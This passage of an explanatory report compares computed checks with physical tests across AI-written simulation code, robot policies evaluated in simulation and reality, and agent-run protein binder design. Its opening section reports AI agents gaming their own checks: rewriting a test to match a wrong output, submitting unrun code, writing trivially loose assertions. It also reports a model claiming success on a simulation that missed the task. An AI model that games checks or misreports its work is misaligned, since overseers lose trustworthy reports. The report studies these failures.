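In 28.5% of runs in the finite element study, the code and its test shared an error, as happened with the agent that drew and tested a 48 mm bracket. For example, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter that describes how metal hardens as it stretches, then used the same misreading to work out the results its tests should expect. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the evaluator's five checks.

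Agents changed the test to fit the output in 12.0% of the runs. On a related task, Kimi K3 wrote a test with the correct expected stress, but its program computed a different value. Kimi then replaced the expected value with a calculation that reproduced the program's wrong answer. It may have believed the test was wrong, since agents often write bad tests, but the effect is the same as reward hacking.

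In 15 runs (6.0%), the agent edited its program after the last test. In one, Luna passed its tests, changed how the program updated the permanent strain and submitted the new version without running it. The evaluator then found a negative total for a quantity that can only grow. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in SimpleAgent, which checked that the program's latest execution had ended without an error but not that the submitted code was the version executed. The CAD harness prevented this by rejecting any claim about code it had not yet measured.

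Loose assertions were the rarest problem, at 4.4%. Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was trying to predict, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. The submitted program failed all six of the evaluator's checks.

### A separate coder and tester

These findings led Hamdi and colleagues to try giving the testing to a different model. One agent wrote the program, and another wrote tests from the specification. The tester could run the program but could not read its source code, so it could not copy the coder's assumptions. It kept its tests from one version to the next, sent the coder written comments and the names of the failed tests, and alone decided when to submit.

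In one run, Fable's first version of a program for rubber-like materials matched a known solution to about eleven decimal places. Astra, as the tester, tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one formula, but 4 failures remained. Astra then moved the entire boundary by the same amount, which should move every interior point by that amount too, but one ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and its third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the hidden evaluator. The decisive test was a generic consistency check, which gives strong evidence of an error when it fails but only weak evidence that the code is correct when it passes.

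When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, the estimated chance of succeeding in all three attempts at a task averaged 88.8%. The best single agent, Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands, reached 78.8% and cost slightly more.

Hamdi and colleagues describe this experiment as exploratory. The table compares each coder working alone in one pass with the same coder paired with the other model as tester. Fable had already reached 79.4% in one pass, without running anything. The researchers never ran Fable or Astra as a single agent that could execute code, so the comparison does not show that separating the roles caused the gain.

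| Coder | Correct alone, of 85 | Correct with tester, of 85 | Three in three, alone | Three in three, with tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74 | 75 | 79.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 79 | 68.8% | 88.8% |

Fable got one more program correct out of 85 when it worked with Astra, the stronger tester by the benchmark's measure. Astra got nine more correct when it worked with Fable, though some of that gain may have come from being able to run its code. A fair test would give a single agent the same tools and budget as the pair.

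The testers approved a program in every run. Of the 85 programs approved in each pairing, 6 were wrong in one pairing and 10 in the other, so the pass reliability was 93% and 88%. On one task, which asks for the interpolation formulas of a particular triangular element, the tester in each pairing approved four wrong programs out of five. Yet every test that Fable and Astra had written for that task in the earlier comparison had succeeded. Rejecting a few faults that researchers have planted is evidently easier than catching the mistakes a strong model makes.

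The CAD study also used a checker that worked separately from the coder, but it did not increase the number of correct parts. However, that checker was the same model as the coder, and it judged a list of measurements instead of writing its own tests. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

### No part was made or loaded

Both benchmarks compare one computation with another. The grader measures a digital solid in the CAD study and runs a reference program in the finite element study. Even a perfect score on the finite element benchmark would only verify that the code solves its equations correctly. It would not validate the model, which requires comparison with physical measurements.

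Both benchmarks also supply the specification. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* also had six models write a whole simulation study from a plain description. Five usually produced a working study. The weakest, Qwen 3.5, succeeded in one of nine sessions. In three others, it reported success on a simulation that ran but did not measure what the description asked for, for example because the pulling force was set to zero.

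Even a correct simulation can leave out something that matters. In the same project, GPT-6 Astra redesigned a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that doctors expand inside a blood vessel. One early design lowered the strain in the tube's bends by about 25% in the agent's simulation, which covered only the expansion. A fuller simulation, which also squeezed the stent down beforehand and tracked damage to the metal, put the reduction at 14%. Both strain figures are still predictions. The fuller simulation also showed that the new design needed about 16% more force to squeeze and that neighbouring bends touched when it was fully compressed.

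Building the parts in a workshop would add further sources of error. In *Can It Actually Work?* (2026), agents designed moving mechanisms in simulation and researchers printed a few of them. The paper warns that turning such designs into working machines requires allowing for uncertainty in both the physics and the fabrication. The two benchmarks leave out at least four things that a physical test of the pump bracket would cover.

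- **Fit.** The CAD study graded parts one at a time, with tolerances much wider than the hundredths of a millimetre that decide whether a shaft turns freely in its bore. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), every part that GPT-6 Astra drew for a vise was a valid solid, but some of them overlapped in the assembly. Software can find such overlaps between digital parts, but not between two machined parts that each differ slightly from the drawing. *MUSE* (2026), a benchmark for parts that fit together, states that matching its reference geometry does not establish strength, suitable material or safe use.
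- **Machining error.** Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has run contests in which teams predict how a metal specimen will tear before laboratories pull it apart. In the first contest, specimens made from the same drawing cracked along two different paths, because some of the holes were slightly out of place. No team had allowed for that.
- **Material defects.** For *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026), researchers printed beams that software had designed and bent them in a test rig. They made three copies of each because prints vary, and they note that voids left by the printer concentrate stress and reduce both stiffness and strength. The digital solid has no voids.
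- **Real loads.** Boyce et al., reporting on the second Sandia contest, list inconsistent assumptions about how the test machine held the specimen, heat from rapid tearing and too little data for calibrating the models. An agent's program and a reference program that read the same input file would share all three problems.

Good models can still predict a great deal. In *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge*, every team correctly predicted where the crack would start in 3D-printed metal with defects and the main path it would take.

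## Paired tests: the same robot policy in simulation and in reality

Robotics researchers can collect the paired data that the engineering benchmarks lack by running the same controller on a simulated robot and a real one. The controller is usually a *policy*, a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next short movement. Many newer policies also take a written instruction, such as "put the blue block into the red bowl". Researchers start both robots from matching positions and count how often the policy succeeds on each.

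### Where the gap comes from

Contact causes much of the mismatch between simulated and real results. Suppose two fingers grip a cup, each pressing with force *F*. They can hold it if 2*μF* is at least the cup's weight, where *μ* is the friction coefficient, a number for how well the surfaces grip. A 500-gram cup weighs 4.9 newtons. If each finger presses with 5 newtons and the simulation sets *μ* to 0.50, the fingers can hold 5.0 newtons and the cup comes up. If the real *μ* is 0.45, they can hold only 4.5 newtons and the cup slips. A 10% error in friction can therefore turn a successful grasp into a failed one, whereas a bracket that is 10% less stiff than the simulation assumed sags only about 10% more.

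Soft objects are even harder to simulate because they can bend in so many ways. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried a standard physics package as a baseline. They had to model a rope as a chain of rigid links and couldn't get a stable simulation of a robot grasping a plush toy.

The policy acts on what its cameras show, so a simulated camera has to match the real one's position and colours. When Zhang and colleagues left the colours of a phone scan uncorrected, the policy pushed a block differently, although the block's simulated physics had not changed.

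The simulated arm also has to respond to commands with the same lag and overshoot as the real motors. X Square Robot replayed recorded commands in simulation and tuned two control settings until the simulated hand stayed within millimetres of the real one (*X2Real Technical Report*, 2026). The delays of the two systems were similar enough to need no correction. But the company cautions that the settings that best match an arm's path may not be the best ones for handling objects, which involves impacts and unmeasured forces.

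These errors compound. If the cup slips a little in simulation but not in reality, the next images differ, the policy outputs different movements, and after a few seconds the two robots may be doing different things.

### Three ways to build the simulator

A *physics engine* moves simulated objects by solving equations of motion, using shapes, masses and friction values that people supply. It has the exact position of every object, so scoring an attempt is easy. But people have to build each simulated scene, and the result may not look much like the real one.

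A *reconstruction* starts from a scan of the real workspace. In *DREAM* (2026), Sato, Matsushima and colleagues build one from a short hand-held video. The scan supplies only the images. A physics engine moves the robot and the objects in a much simpler world, where a bare ground plane replaces the scanned surroundings. A scene can therefore look right and still have the wrong friction.

A *learned video model* predicts the next image from earlier images and the robot's command. The policy acts on the predicted image, the model predicts another, and so on. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on a large collection of real robot recordings. Researchers don't have to enter friction values or build a scene, but objects sometimes vanish from the video, and sustained contact remains difficult. The model also doesn't output object positions that could be scored, so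 a second AI model judges from the video how much of the task the robot completed.

### Correlation and rank violation

Most studies report two measures of agreement. The *correlation*, *r*, describes how closely the pairs of simulated and real scores follow a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line and about 0 if there is no linear relation. (Some studies use the rank correlation, which replaces each score with its place in the order.)

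*Mean maximum rank violation* measures how badly a simulator could mislead someone choosing between policies. For each policy, one looks at the other policies that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest difference in real success among those pairs, and then averages over all policies. With *R*ᵢ for the real success rate of policy *i* and *n* policies,

violation = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|,

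where *j* runs only over the policies in the wrong order relative to *i*, and the maximum is zero if there are none.

Take three policies with the following success rates.

| Policy | Real | Simulated | Largest violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The simulator ranks B ahead of A, although A is really better by 0.2. It correctly places C below both. The average over the three policies is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13. The correlation is fairly high, at 0.80, even though the simulator ranks the wrong policy first.

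Neither measure detects a constant error. If the simulated rates were 0.65, 0.45 and 0.15, each would be 0.15 too low, but the correlation would still be 1 and the violation 0. Developers could use that simulator to choose a policy, but it would mislead them about whether the policy is good enough to use.

Real success rates are also uncertain. With 20 trials each, a policy that truly succeeds 80% of the time will tie with or lose to one that succeeds 60% of the time in about one comparison in ten, so two rounds of real testing would sometimes rank policies differently too.

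### What the paired studies found

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks in three existing simulation benchmarks built on physics engines and on a real robot. The table lists it with four other comparisons.

| Study | Simulator | Compared | Agreement with reality |
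| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *A Practical Recipe* | Three physics engines | 5 policies, 1,115 real trials | Average rank correlation 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 |
| X Square Robot | Physics engine | 1 policy on 8 tasks | *r* = 0.74 for success, 0.84 for partial progress |
| Sato and colleagues | Reconstruction | 3 policies on 2 tasks, 15 trials each | *r* = 0.98 and 0.99, no rank violation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reconstruction with soft objects | Versions of 4 policies on 3 tasks, 16 to 27 trials each | *r* = 0.90 to 0.94 |
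| Jeon and colleagues | Learned video model | 8 policies, 4,186 simulated trials | *r* = 0.989 |

These correlations can't be used to rank the simulators, because the studies compared different things. A correlation tends to be higher when the policies range from very poor to excellent. Sato and colleagues added a third policy partly to widen the range, and Zhang and colleagues included half-trained versions of each policy. Telling such versions apart is still useful. One of Zhang and colleagues' toy-packing policies got worse between 5,000 and 7,000 training steps, and the simulation showed the same decline as the real robot.

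In Sato and colleagues' study, policies scored 7 to 14 percentage points lower in the reconstruction than in reality in five of six comparisons and the same in the sixth, but they ranked in the same order on both tasks. With 15 trials, one success is worth 6.7 points, so each gap was about one or two trials. A random ordering of three policies would be right one time in six. The result is encouraging but needs to be repeated with more policies.

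Simulators also don't all err in the same direction. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of four policies in a learned video model and on a real robot, from 20 starting positions per task. Simulated and real scores rose together on all four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of them. So engineers can't apply a standard correction to a new simulator's scores without first comparing them with results from a real robot.

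*A Practical Recipe* shows that agreement between simulation and reality depends heavily on what varies. It tested four kinds of change: lighting and image quality, layout, the wording of the instruction, and the object the robot had to handle. The VLA-Arena benchmark ranked the five policies in the same order as the real tests when the wording changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the visual conditions changed. REALM, the best benchmark, was the only one that ranked the four kinds of change by harm as the real tests did, with visual changes hurting least and unfamiliar objects most. But it made wording changes look about twice as harmful, relative to the other kinds, as they really were. Training the policies briefly on REALM data raised its average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88, though the paper warns that too much of this training makes policies fit fixed movements. Each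 real success rate for one task and condition came from only five trials.

Zhang and colleagues tested the causes of the gap separately, by spoiling one part of their simulator at a time.

| Version | Plush toy | Rope | T-shaped block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full simulator | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Colours not corrected | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Physical properties not fitted | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
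| Standard physics package | – | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The figures are correlations with real success. Fitting the physical properties meant tuning a network of simulated springs until it moved like the object in a video of somebody handling it. This mattered most for the toy. For the rigid block, the wrong colours lowered the correlation far more than the wrong friction did. The standard package's rank violation on the rope task, 0.27, was fairly modest only because nearly every policy failed there, which left few chances to put two of them in the wrong order.

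X Square Robot's study found a correlation of 0.84 between one policy's progress in simulation and in reality across eight tasks. This shows that the simulator can identify which tasks are hard for that policy, but not that it can rank different policies. The correlation was 0.99 on the five easier tasks, and the three that require precision lowered it.

The recordings show why. In a task that involved moving a bowl and putting a spoon in it, the policy succeeded every time in reality and 80% of the time in simulation. But the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one needed about ten attempts in nearly every run. The success rates roughly agree because the task allowed retries. In a second task, putting a pair of glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. A failed attempt could fold the glasses' legs, which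 left the policy in a situation its training had not covered. The same fault is visible in the gripper's movements in both tasks, but an agent that read only the success rates would conclude that the spoon simulation was accurate.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, treat the simulator as an instrument with an unknown bias and measure that bias with real trials. They run many simulated trials, choose some of the same situations at random, and repeat those on the real robot. The estimate is

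real success ≈ simulated mean + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

If the simulated trials average 0.70 and the real results average 0.12 lower than the simulated ones in the paired situations, the estimate is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58. The correction works whatever caused the bias, so testers don't need to find out whether it was friction or lighting.

The number of real trials this saves depends on whether simulation and reality agree case by case. The table compares each of two hypothetical simulators with 100 real trials.

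| | Both succeed | Only simulation succeeds | Only reality succeeds | Both fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator 1 | 58 | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| Simulator 2 | 41 | 29 | 17 | 13 |

In 100 paired trials, both simulators succeed 70 times and the real robot 58 times, so the average difference (real minus simulated) is −0.12 for both. With Simulator 1, the difference is zero in 88 pairs, and a few pairs are enough to estimate the average well. With Simulator 2, the difference varies more, among −1, 0 and 1, so an equally good estimate takes more pairs.

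If simulated trials are free, the uncertainty of the estimate depends on the variance of these differences divided by the number of pairs. The variance is 0.106 for the first simulator and 0.446 for the second. Real outcomes on their own have a variance of 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244. Matching the precision of 100 real trials without a simulator would therefore take about 43 pairs with the first and 183 with the second. In the second case it would be better to throw the simulator away and average the real results. (Giving the simulated scores less weight avoids the loss, but it can't produce information the simulator doesn't have.)

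Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a real arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each estimate used 60 paired objects or situations. For one policy, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For another policy, tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method no longer reduced the number of real trials. The 0.59 correlation apparently came mostly from that position being hard in both simulation and reality.

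To get even the better correlations, the researchers used the same random seed in simulation and in reality, and averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real one. The guarantee assumes that all the situations come from the same population. Most of the extra simulated objects came from a public library and had no real counterpart in the laboratory, so the guarantee holds only as far as the library objects resemble the laboratory ones.

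### Will this attempt work?

Averages are enough for choosing a policy, but an agent about to close a gripper needs to know whether that grasp will hold. Simulators 1 and 2 have the same average error, and if that error were the same for every policy, both would rank policies perfectly. But they differ greatly as checks on a single attempt. When Simulator 1 predicts success, the real attempt succeeds 58 times out of 70 (83%), and when it predicts failure, the real attempt always fails. With Simulator 2, the real attempt succeeds about as often after a predicted success (59%) as after a predicted failure (57%), so a predicted success is almost no evidence that the real attempt will succeed.

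One can't tell from a high correlation between policies which kind of simulator one has. Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images so that the robot seemed to be in a spacecraft, a mine tunnel or an underwater station, and ran the eight policies again in the video model. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the original real-world leaderboard, although no real trial had taken place in any such setting. Good policies tend to do better almost everywhere, so a simulator can rank them correctly without getting the details of any scene right. Agreement with the leaderboard also improved as they added trials, as one would expect if the errors in single trials were large and partly averaged out.

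Badithela and colleagues call predicting the outcome from a particular start "extremely challenging". This is partly because the real robot doesn't always get the same result from the same start. Small changes in lighting or placement can change the result, and some policies contain deliberate randomness. If attempts from a given position succeed seven times in ten, even a perfect simulator can predict only a 70% chance of success.

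A robot can instead act first and then check whether the attempt worked. In *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), Cui, Rayyan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each real attempt and allowed the robot up to ten retries. This raised the success rate from 81% to 90% for picking up objects and from 80% to 91% for opening doors and drawers. Most of the remaining failures were false passes, in which GPT-4o accepted a failed attempt and the robot stopped trying.

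The retry ceiling also appears on hardware. If GPT-4o passed every good grasp and its false passes caused all the remaining failures, the rise in success from 81% to 90% would mean that it accepted nearly half of the failed grasps. This is only a rough inference, because retries on a difficult object aren't independent.

Cui and colleagues then let a language model call the robot's skills as tools. The robot cleared a table in all ten runs. It fetched a bag of coffee from a cupboard in only six, mostly because the door passed the check when it was only half open and the arm then hit it. A camera image supplies new data, but a person or program still has to interpret it correctly.

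The same team also used simulation to compare versions of the picking policy. They tested four versions in a fast, visually crude simulator and in 250 real runs, with an evaluator who did not know the simulated scores. The two sets of results agreed well. In simulation, one version often failed to lift objects high enough. This led the researchers to find many recorded demonstrations in which the hand barely moved after grasping, and they removed those frames from the training data.

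### Language models that write robot code and rewards

Language models can also write code used to train robots. In Eureka (2023), by Ma, Liang and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote *reward functions*, short programs that score a robot's behaviour while it learns by trial and error. The system trained a policy with each reward function in simulation, returned the results to GPT-4 and asked for a better version. Its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, but these results showed only that the policies worked in simulation.

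DrEureka (2024), from an overlapping team, extended this work to hardware. The language model also chose how widely to vary quantities such as friction and mass during training, and a real four-legged robot then balanced and walked on a yoga ball. This variation, known as *domain randomisation*, produces a policy that works across a range of possible values. It doesn't reveal the true friction, but the true value matters less as long as it lies within the range.

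In Sato and colleagues' system, a user films a workspace and types an instruction, which GPT-4o-mini translates into both a symbolic goal and a series of success checks. A planner works out robot movements, and the software varies them and runs them in simulation. Only about a third of the varied attempts passed both the checks and a filter for physically implausible motion. The attempts that passed became training data for policies that the researchers ran on a real arm.

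To define success, the model must choose from thirteen ready-made checks and fill in the objects, and the software rejects anything malformed. Sato and colleagues argue that mistakes therefore lead to missing demonstrations, not wrong ones. That seems right for malformed output, but the software would still accept a well-formed check that names the wrong bowl.

In three of four comparisons on the real robot, a policy trained on 1,000 generated demonstrations succeeded more often than one trained on 100 that people had recorded by steering the arm, but only by a single trial each time. The stronger policy, for example, put the block in the bowl in 14 of 15 trials (93.3%) with generated data and 13 (86.7%) with human data. In the fourth comparison, the weaker policy packed the fruit in one of 15 trials with generated data and four with human data. These results suggest that the generated data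 did about as well in three cases and possibly worse in one. The generated demonstrations also took far less human time.

An agent that has a simulator may still not experiment with it. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, gave language models a simulated arm and asked them to build structures from blocks. One task was to balance two blocks side by side on a third, which works if the bottom block is turned by 45 degrees. Claude Opus 4.6 kept stacking the blocks straight, and they kept falling. On another task, it planned around an untested assumption that one way of gripping was inaccurate. The agents had only three rounds per task, and newer models may explore more.

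X Square Robot tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, by having it control a simulated two-armed robot directly. Astra received camera images and sent a position for each hand and a command for each gripper. It completed 36% of tasks under unfamiliar conditions, compared with 34% for the company's own trained policy. It did better on tasks that needed reasoning and worse on those that needed skilled handling. But Astra took more than 30 seconds to make each decision, and the simulation was paused during that time. Its success rate therefore can't be applied to a real robot, particularly for tasks such as picking an object off a moving turntable.

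## Laboratory tests of proteins that software selected

As part of their normal work, protein designers use software to score thousands of candidate proteins, and a laboratory makes some of them and measures what they do. The result is paired data, with a computed check (the score) and a physical test (the measurement) for each protein tested.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A *binder* is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell, because their surfaces fit together. Binders can block a disease protein or mark a cancer cell for the immune system. Designers now often build binders *de novo*, without starting from a natural protein.

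### From sequence to score

Typically, one program generates the rough path of the binder's chain against the target, and a second program chooses the amino acids. A *structure predictor*, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, then uses the amino-acid sequences of both proteins to predict how they fold and where they touch. These predictors were trained on structures determined in laboratories.

A structure predictor also estimates its own error. For each pair of amino acids, one in the binder and one in the target, it gives the expected error in their relative position, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The score ipAE averages these errors, so lower is better. Two other scores, ipTM and ipSAE, convert each error *e* into a number between 0 and 1,

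1/(1 + (*e*/*d*₀)²),

where *d*₀ is a length that depends on the size of the proteins, and combine the results so that higher is better. ipSAE leaves out pairs with large errors, so a floppy tail far from the contact doesn't drag the score down.

These scores all measure the predictor's confidence in where it places the two proteins, not how strongly the proteins attract each other. Only experiments could show whether the scores are related to binding.

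A common binding test is surface plasmon resonance. A technician fixes the designed protein to a thin metal film and washes the target over it at rising concentrations. Target molecules that attach change how the film reflects light. Binding strength is reported as the *dissociation constant*, *K*_D, the target concentration at which half of the binder molecules hold a target molecule, so a lower value means tighter binding. At target concentration *c*, the occupied share of the binder is *c*/(*c* + *K*_D). Many tests stop at 1,000 nanomolar (nM), where a binder with a *K*_D of 10 nM is 99% occupied and one with a *K*_D of 10,000 nM is 9% occupied. A protein reported as a "non-binder" may therefore bind too weakly for the test to detect.

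Laboratories can measure only a small share of what software generates. Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, generated about 2 million designs for each of four targets and tested about 20,000 per target. They could test that many only because they displayed the designs on yeast cells and sorted them in bulk. Laboratories that make and measure proteins one at a time usually test tens or hundreds.

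### How a filter raises the hit rate

Suppose that 11% of 1,000 designs bind, and that a filter passes 60% of the binders and 10% of the non-binders. It passes 66 of the 110 binders and 89 of the 890 non-binders, so 66 of the 155 selected designs, or 43%, bind. The ratio of the new hit rate to the old one, here 3.9, is called the *enrichment*. To find ten binders, a laboratory would need about 91 tests without the filter and 23 or 24 with it. However, it would miss the 44 binders among the 845 rejected designs.

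This filter can raise the hit rate at most sixfold (60/10), so it helps much less when nearly all candidates fail. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that older design methods generally had success rates below 1%, and below 0.01% on some targets. If one candidate in 1,000 binds, the filter raises the hit rate to only 0.6%, and a laboratory that tests 100 of the selected designs will more likely than not find no binders.

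### Which scores predict binding

Overath and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of scores, in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*. They collected 3,766 designs that laboratories had tested against 15 targets. Most of the designs didn't bind. They ran every design through the same four prediction programs and extracted more than 200 features, including confidence scores, computed energies and measures of how well the surfaces fit.

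The AlphaFold 3 confidence score ipSAE was the best single predictor of binding. Its average precision was 1.4 times that of the widely used ipAE. *Average precision* is based on a list of designs ranked from best score to worst. Each binder gets a value, which is the share of designs from the top of the list down to that binder that bind, and average precision is the mean of these values. If the only binders in a list of five rank first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. For a long list in random order, it is about equal to the share of all designs that bind. Adding measures of surface fit and contact energy to the confidence scores improved the predictions further.

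Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, reanalysed 3,532 of these designs, covering 13 targets, with newer predictors. Of these, 391 had bound, which is the 11% in the example above. Averaged over the targets, average precision was 0.55 for AlphaFold 3's ipSAE, 0.62 for the newer ESMFold2-Fast, and 0.66 for a combination of three predictors. The gains are uncertain because there were only 13 targets, and the 95% interval for the combination's advantage over AlphaFold 3 runs from 0.02 to 0.26.

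Both the hit rate and the usefulness of the scores depend on the target. Overath and colleagues report that performance varied between targets, although simple models built on a few AlphaFold 3 features carried over well between datasets. *AI-enabled discovery and biochemical optimization of minibinders targeting cancer cell-surface proteins* found that success rates varied widely even among three targets from the same protein family.

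No predictor is best on every target. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested several predictors on designs that researchers had measured without first filtering them with AlphaFold, so the data include many designs that a modern filter would reject. The predictors' top 1% selections contained largely different binders, so a designer who requires several predictors to agree will discard many binders. Pooling the selections finds more binders but also requires more tests.

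### A campaign run by an agent

Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, also had Claude run the whole design process. Its instructions were a protocol of about 16,000 words describing the stages of a campaign, the available programs and the criteria for choosing designs. The protocol did not specify where on a target the designs should bind or provide starting sequences. The operator chose the targets, paid for computing and ordered the finished designs. During the campaigns, the only human messages to Claude were short instructions to resume after a technical failure.

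Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, did the rest. They read about each target, chose a surface to bind, installed the design programs, generated and improved candidates, and delivered a ranked list of 30 designs per target. The protocol also required them to check that the confidence score could identify known binders of a target before relying on it. In some sessions, a model had 48 hours for 14 targets, and in others, 24 hours for one.

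Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and measured the 1,440 designs for 16 targets without knowing which model had produced them or how it had ranked them. One target, the mature form of the muscle regulator GDF-8, clumped together during the tests, so its 120 designs gave no usable result. Of the other 1,320 designs, 354 bound, a hit rate of 27%.

| Target | Designs that bound | Hit rate |
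| --- | --- | --- |
| TREM2, a receptor on immune cells | 72 of 90 | 80% |
| VEGF-A, a growth factor for blood vessels | 54 of 90 | 60% |
| IL-7Rα, an immune receptor | 49 of 90 | 54% |
| RBX1, part of the cell's protein-disposal system | 28 of 90 | 31% |
| Latent GDF-8, the inactive form | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Nipah G, a virus surface protein | 19 of 90 | 21% |
| EGFR, a growth factor receptor | 10 of 90 | 11% |
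| TNFα, an inflammation signal | 12 of 150 | 8% |
| BBF-14, an artificial protein | 3 of 90 | 3% |
| 15-PGDH, an enzyme | 1 of 30 | 3% |
| MBP, a bacterial sugar-binding protein | 0 of 90 | 0% |
| PD-L1, TrkA, BHRF1 and SpCas9 combined | 92 of 360 | 26% |

A known MBP binder attached on the same plates, so the assay doesn't explain the failure on MBP. Some campaigns also failed on targets where others succeeded. Mythos Preview designed all 14 binders of latent GDF-8, while Opus 4.8's 30 designs for it all failed. Opus 4.8 designed all 12 binders of TNFα, and Mythos Preview's designs for it failed. Shanehsazzadeh ran each combination of model, format and target only once, so these differences may be luck.

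Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time. On the 13 targets it attempted both ways, 143 of 390 designs bound in the single-target sessions, compared with 104 of 390 in the joint session. But the single-target sessions also had 2.8 times the computing budget per target, so either the format or the larger budget could explain the gain.

The count of 354 depends slightly on who interprets the measurements. The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the designs that both had measured, and Claude models combined their results into a final classification under Shanehsazzadeh's direction. Adaptyv Bio's classification alone gives 336 binders. Many designs were also variants of one another. For example, eight of the 12 TNFα binders share one backbone. Counting only the best-ranked design from each of the 809 backbones gives a hit rate of 25%.

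An open competition on RBX1 offers a rough comparison with other designers. In that contest, 9 of 245 de novo designs bound, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. Shanehsazzadeh had the winning entry remade and measured alongside Claude's designs. Its *K*_D was 45 nM, compared with 3.9 nM for Claude's best design. Claude had an advantage, though, because its reading list included the competition's results. On two of the six targets with such contests, EGFR and 15-PGDH, Claude's hit rate was statistically indistinguishable from the entrants'.

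### Did the agent's ranking predict binding?

Within a target, the ranking predicted binding to some extent. The three largest campaigns produced 41 ranked lists. Of the top-ranked designs, 49% bound, compared with 44% of the top five and 28% of all 30 on each list. The ranking's average precision was 0.48, compared with 0.35 expected from a random order.

Testing only the top five designs on each list would have taken 205 assays instead of 1,230 and still found a binder for 13 of the 14 targets that had any. Some of that saving is due to high hit rates rather than good ranking. On TREM2, almost any five designs would have included a binder.

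Claude's own judgement did not measurably improve the score. Its ranking closely followed the structure predictors' confidence, and the confidence score alone, recomputed under uniform settings, did slightly better (0.52).

The scores were a poor guide to which campaigns would fail. Targets with higher-scoring designs tended to have higher hit rates, but the median scores were 0.68 to 0.70 for MBP, BBF-14 and 15-PGDH and 0.72 for VEGF-A and Nipah G. The 90 MBP designs typically scored almost as high as the 90 for VEGF-A, of which 54 bound. Among the designs that bound, score correlated only weakly with binding strength (0.16).

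The scores did not separate the delivered designs better, partly because Claude had already selected these designs with the same predictors and had improved most of them in simulation. Shanehsazzadeh later scored the designs with seven predictors that were not part of the ranking. Together, these reached an average precision of 0.57, compared with 0.52 for the three that Claude had used. This difference would be expected if selecting designs by a score makes that score less informative about the selected designs, but the seven may simply have been a better combination.

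Some design programs search directly for sequences that a predictor scores highly. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *ProteoCraft* that such a search can exploit flaws in the predictor. Their program uses the predictor's internal signals only to propose changes, then runs the full predictor on each new sequence. They also checked the designs with a different predictor. In the laboratory, 82.9% of their designs for PD-L1 bound to it, so a search guided by a predictor can work very well on at least some targets.

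In the Claude campaign, a simpler computed check failed to predict which binders would also attach to the mouse version of their human target. Drug developers often want such binders so that they can test them in animals. The check counted the amino acids under the binder that differ between the two species. Of the binders with no such differences, 36% attached to the mouse protein, compared with 52% of those with five or more. The choice of target mattered far more. Of the 69 TREM2 binders, 68 also bound mouse TREM2, but only 2 of the 36 PD-L1 binders bound mouse PD-L1.

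### Enzymes are harder to judge

An enzyme must bind a molecule and also speed up a chemical reaction, usually by holding the molecule while a few *catalytic* amino acids help to break or form its bonds. A predicted structure shows where those amino acids sit, but not how fast the reaction runs.

In October 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Do in-silico metrics filter designed enzymes for catalysis?*, tested 33 metrics that designers use or could use to filter enzymes. They compared them by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a metric puts a randomly chosen active enzyme and a randomly chosen inactive one in the right order, with ties counting as half. A perfect metric scores 1 and a coin flip 0.5. With 16 active and 176 inactive enzymes there are 2,816 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.80 means that the metric orders about 2,250 of them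 correctly. (A metric that is consistently wrong is just as informative, so the study reverses any score below 0.5.)

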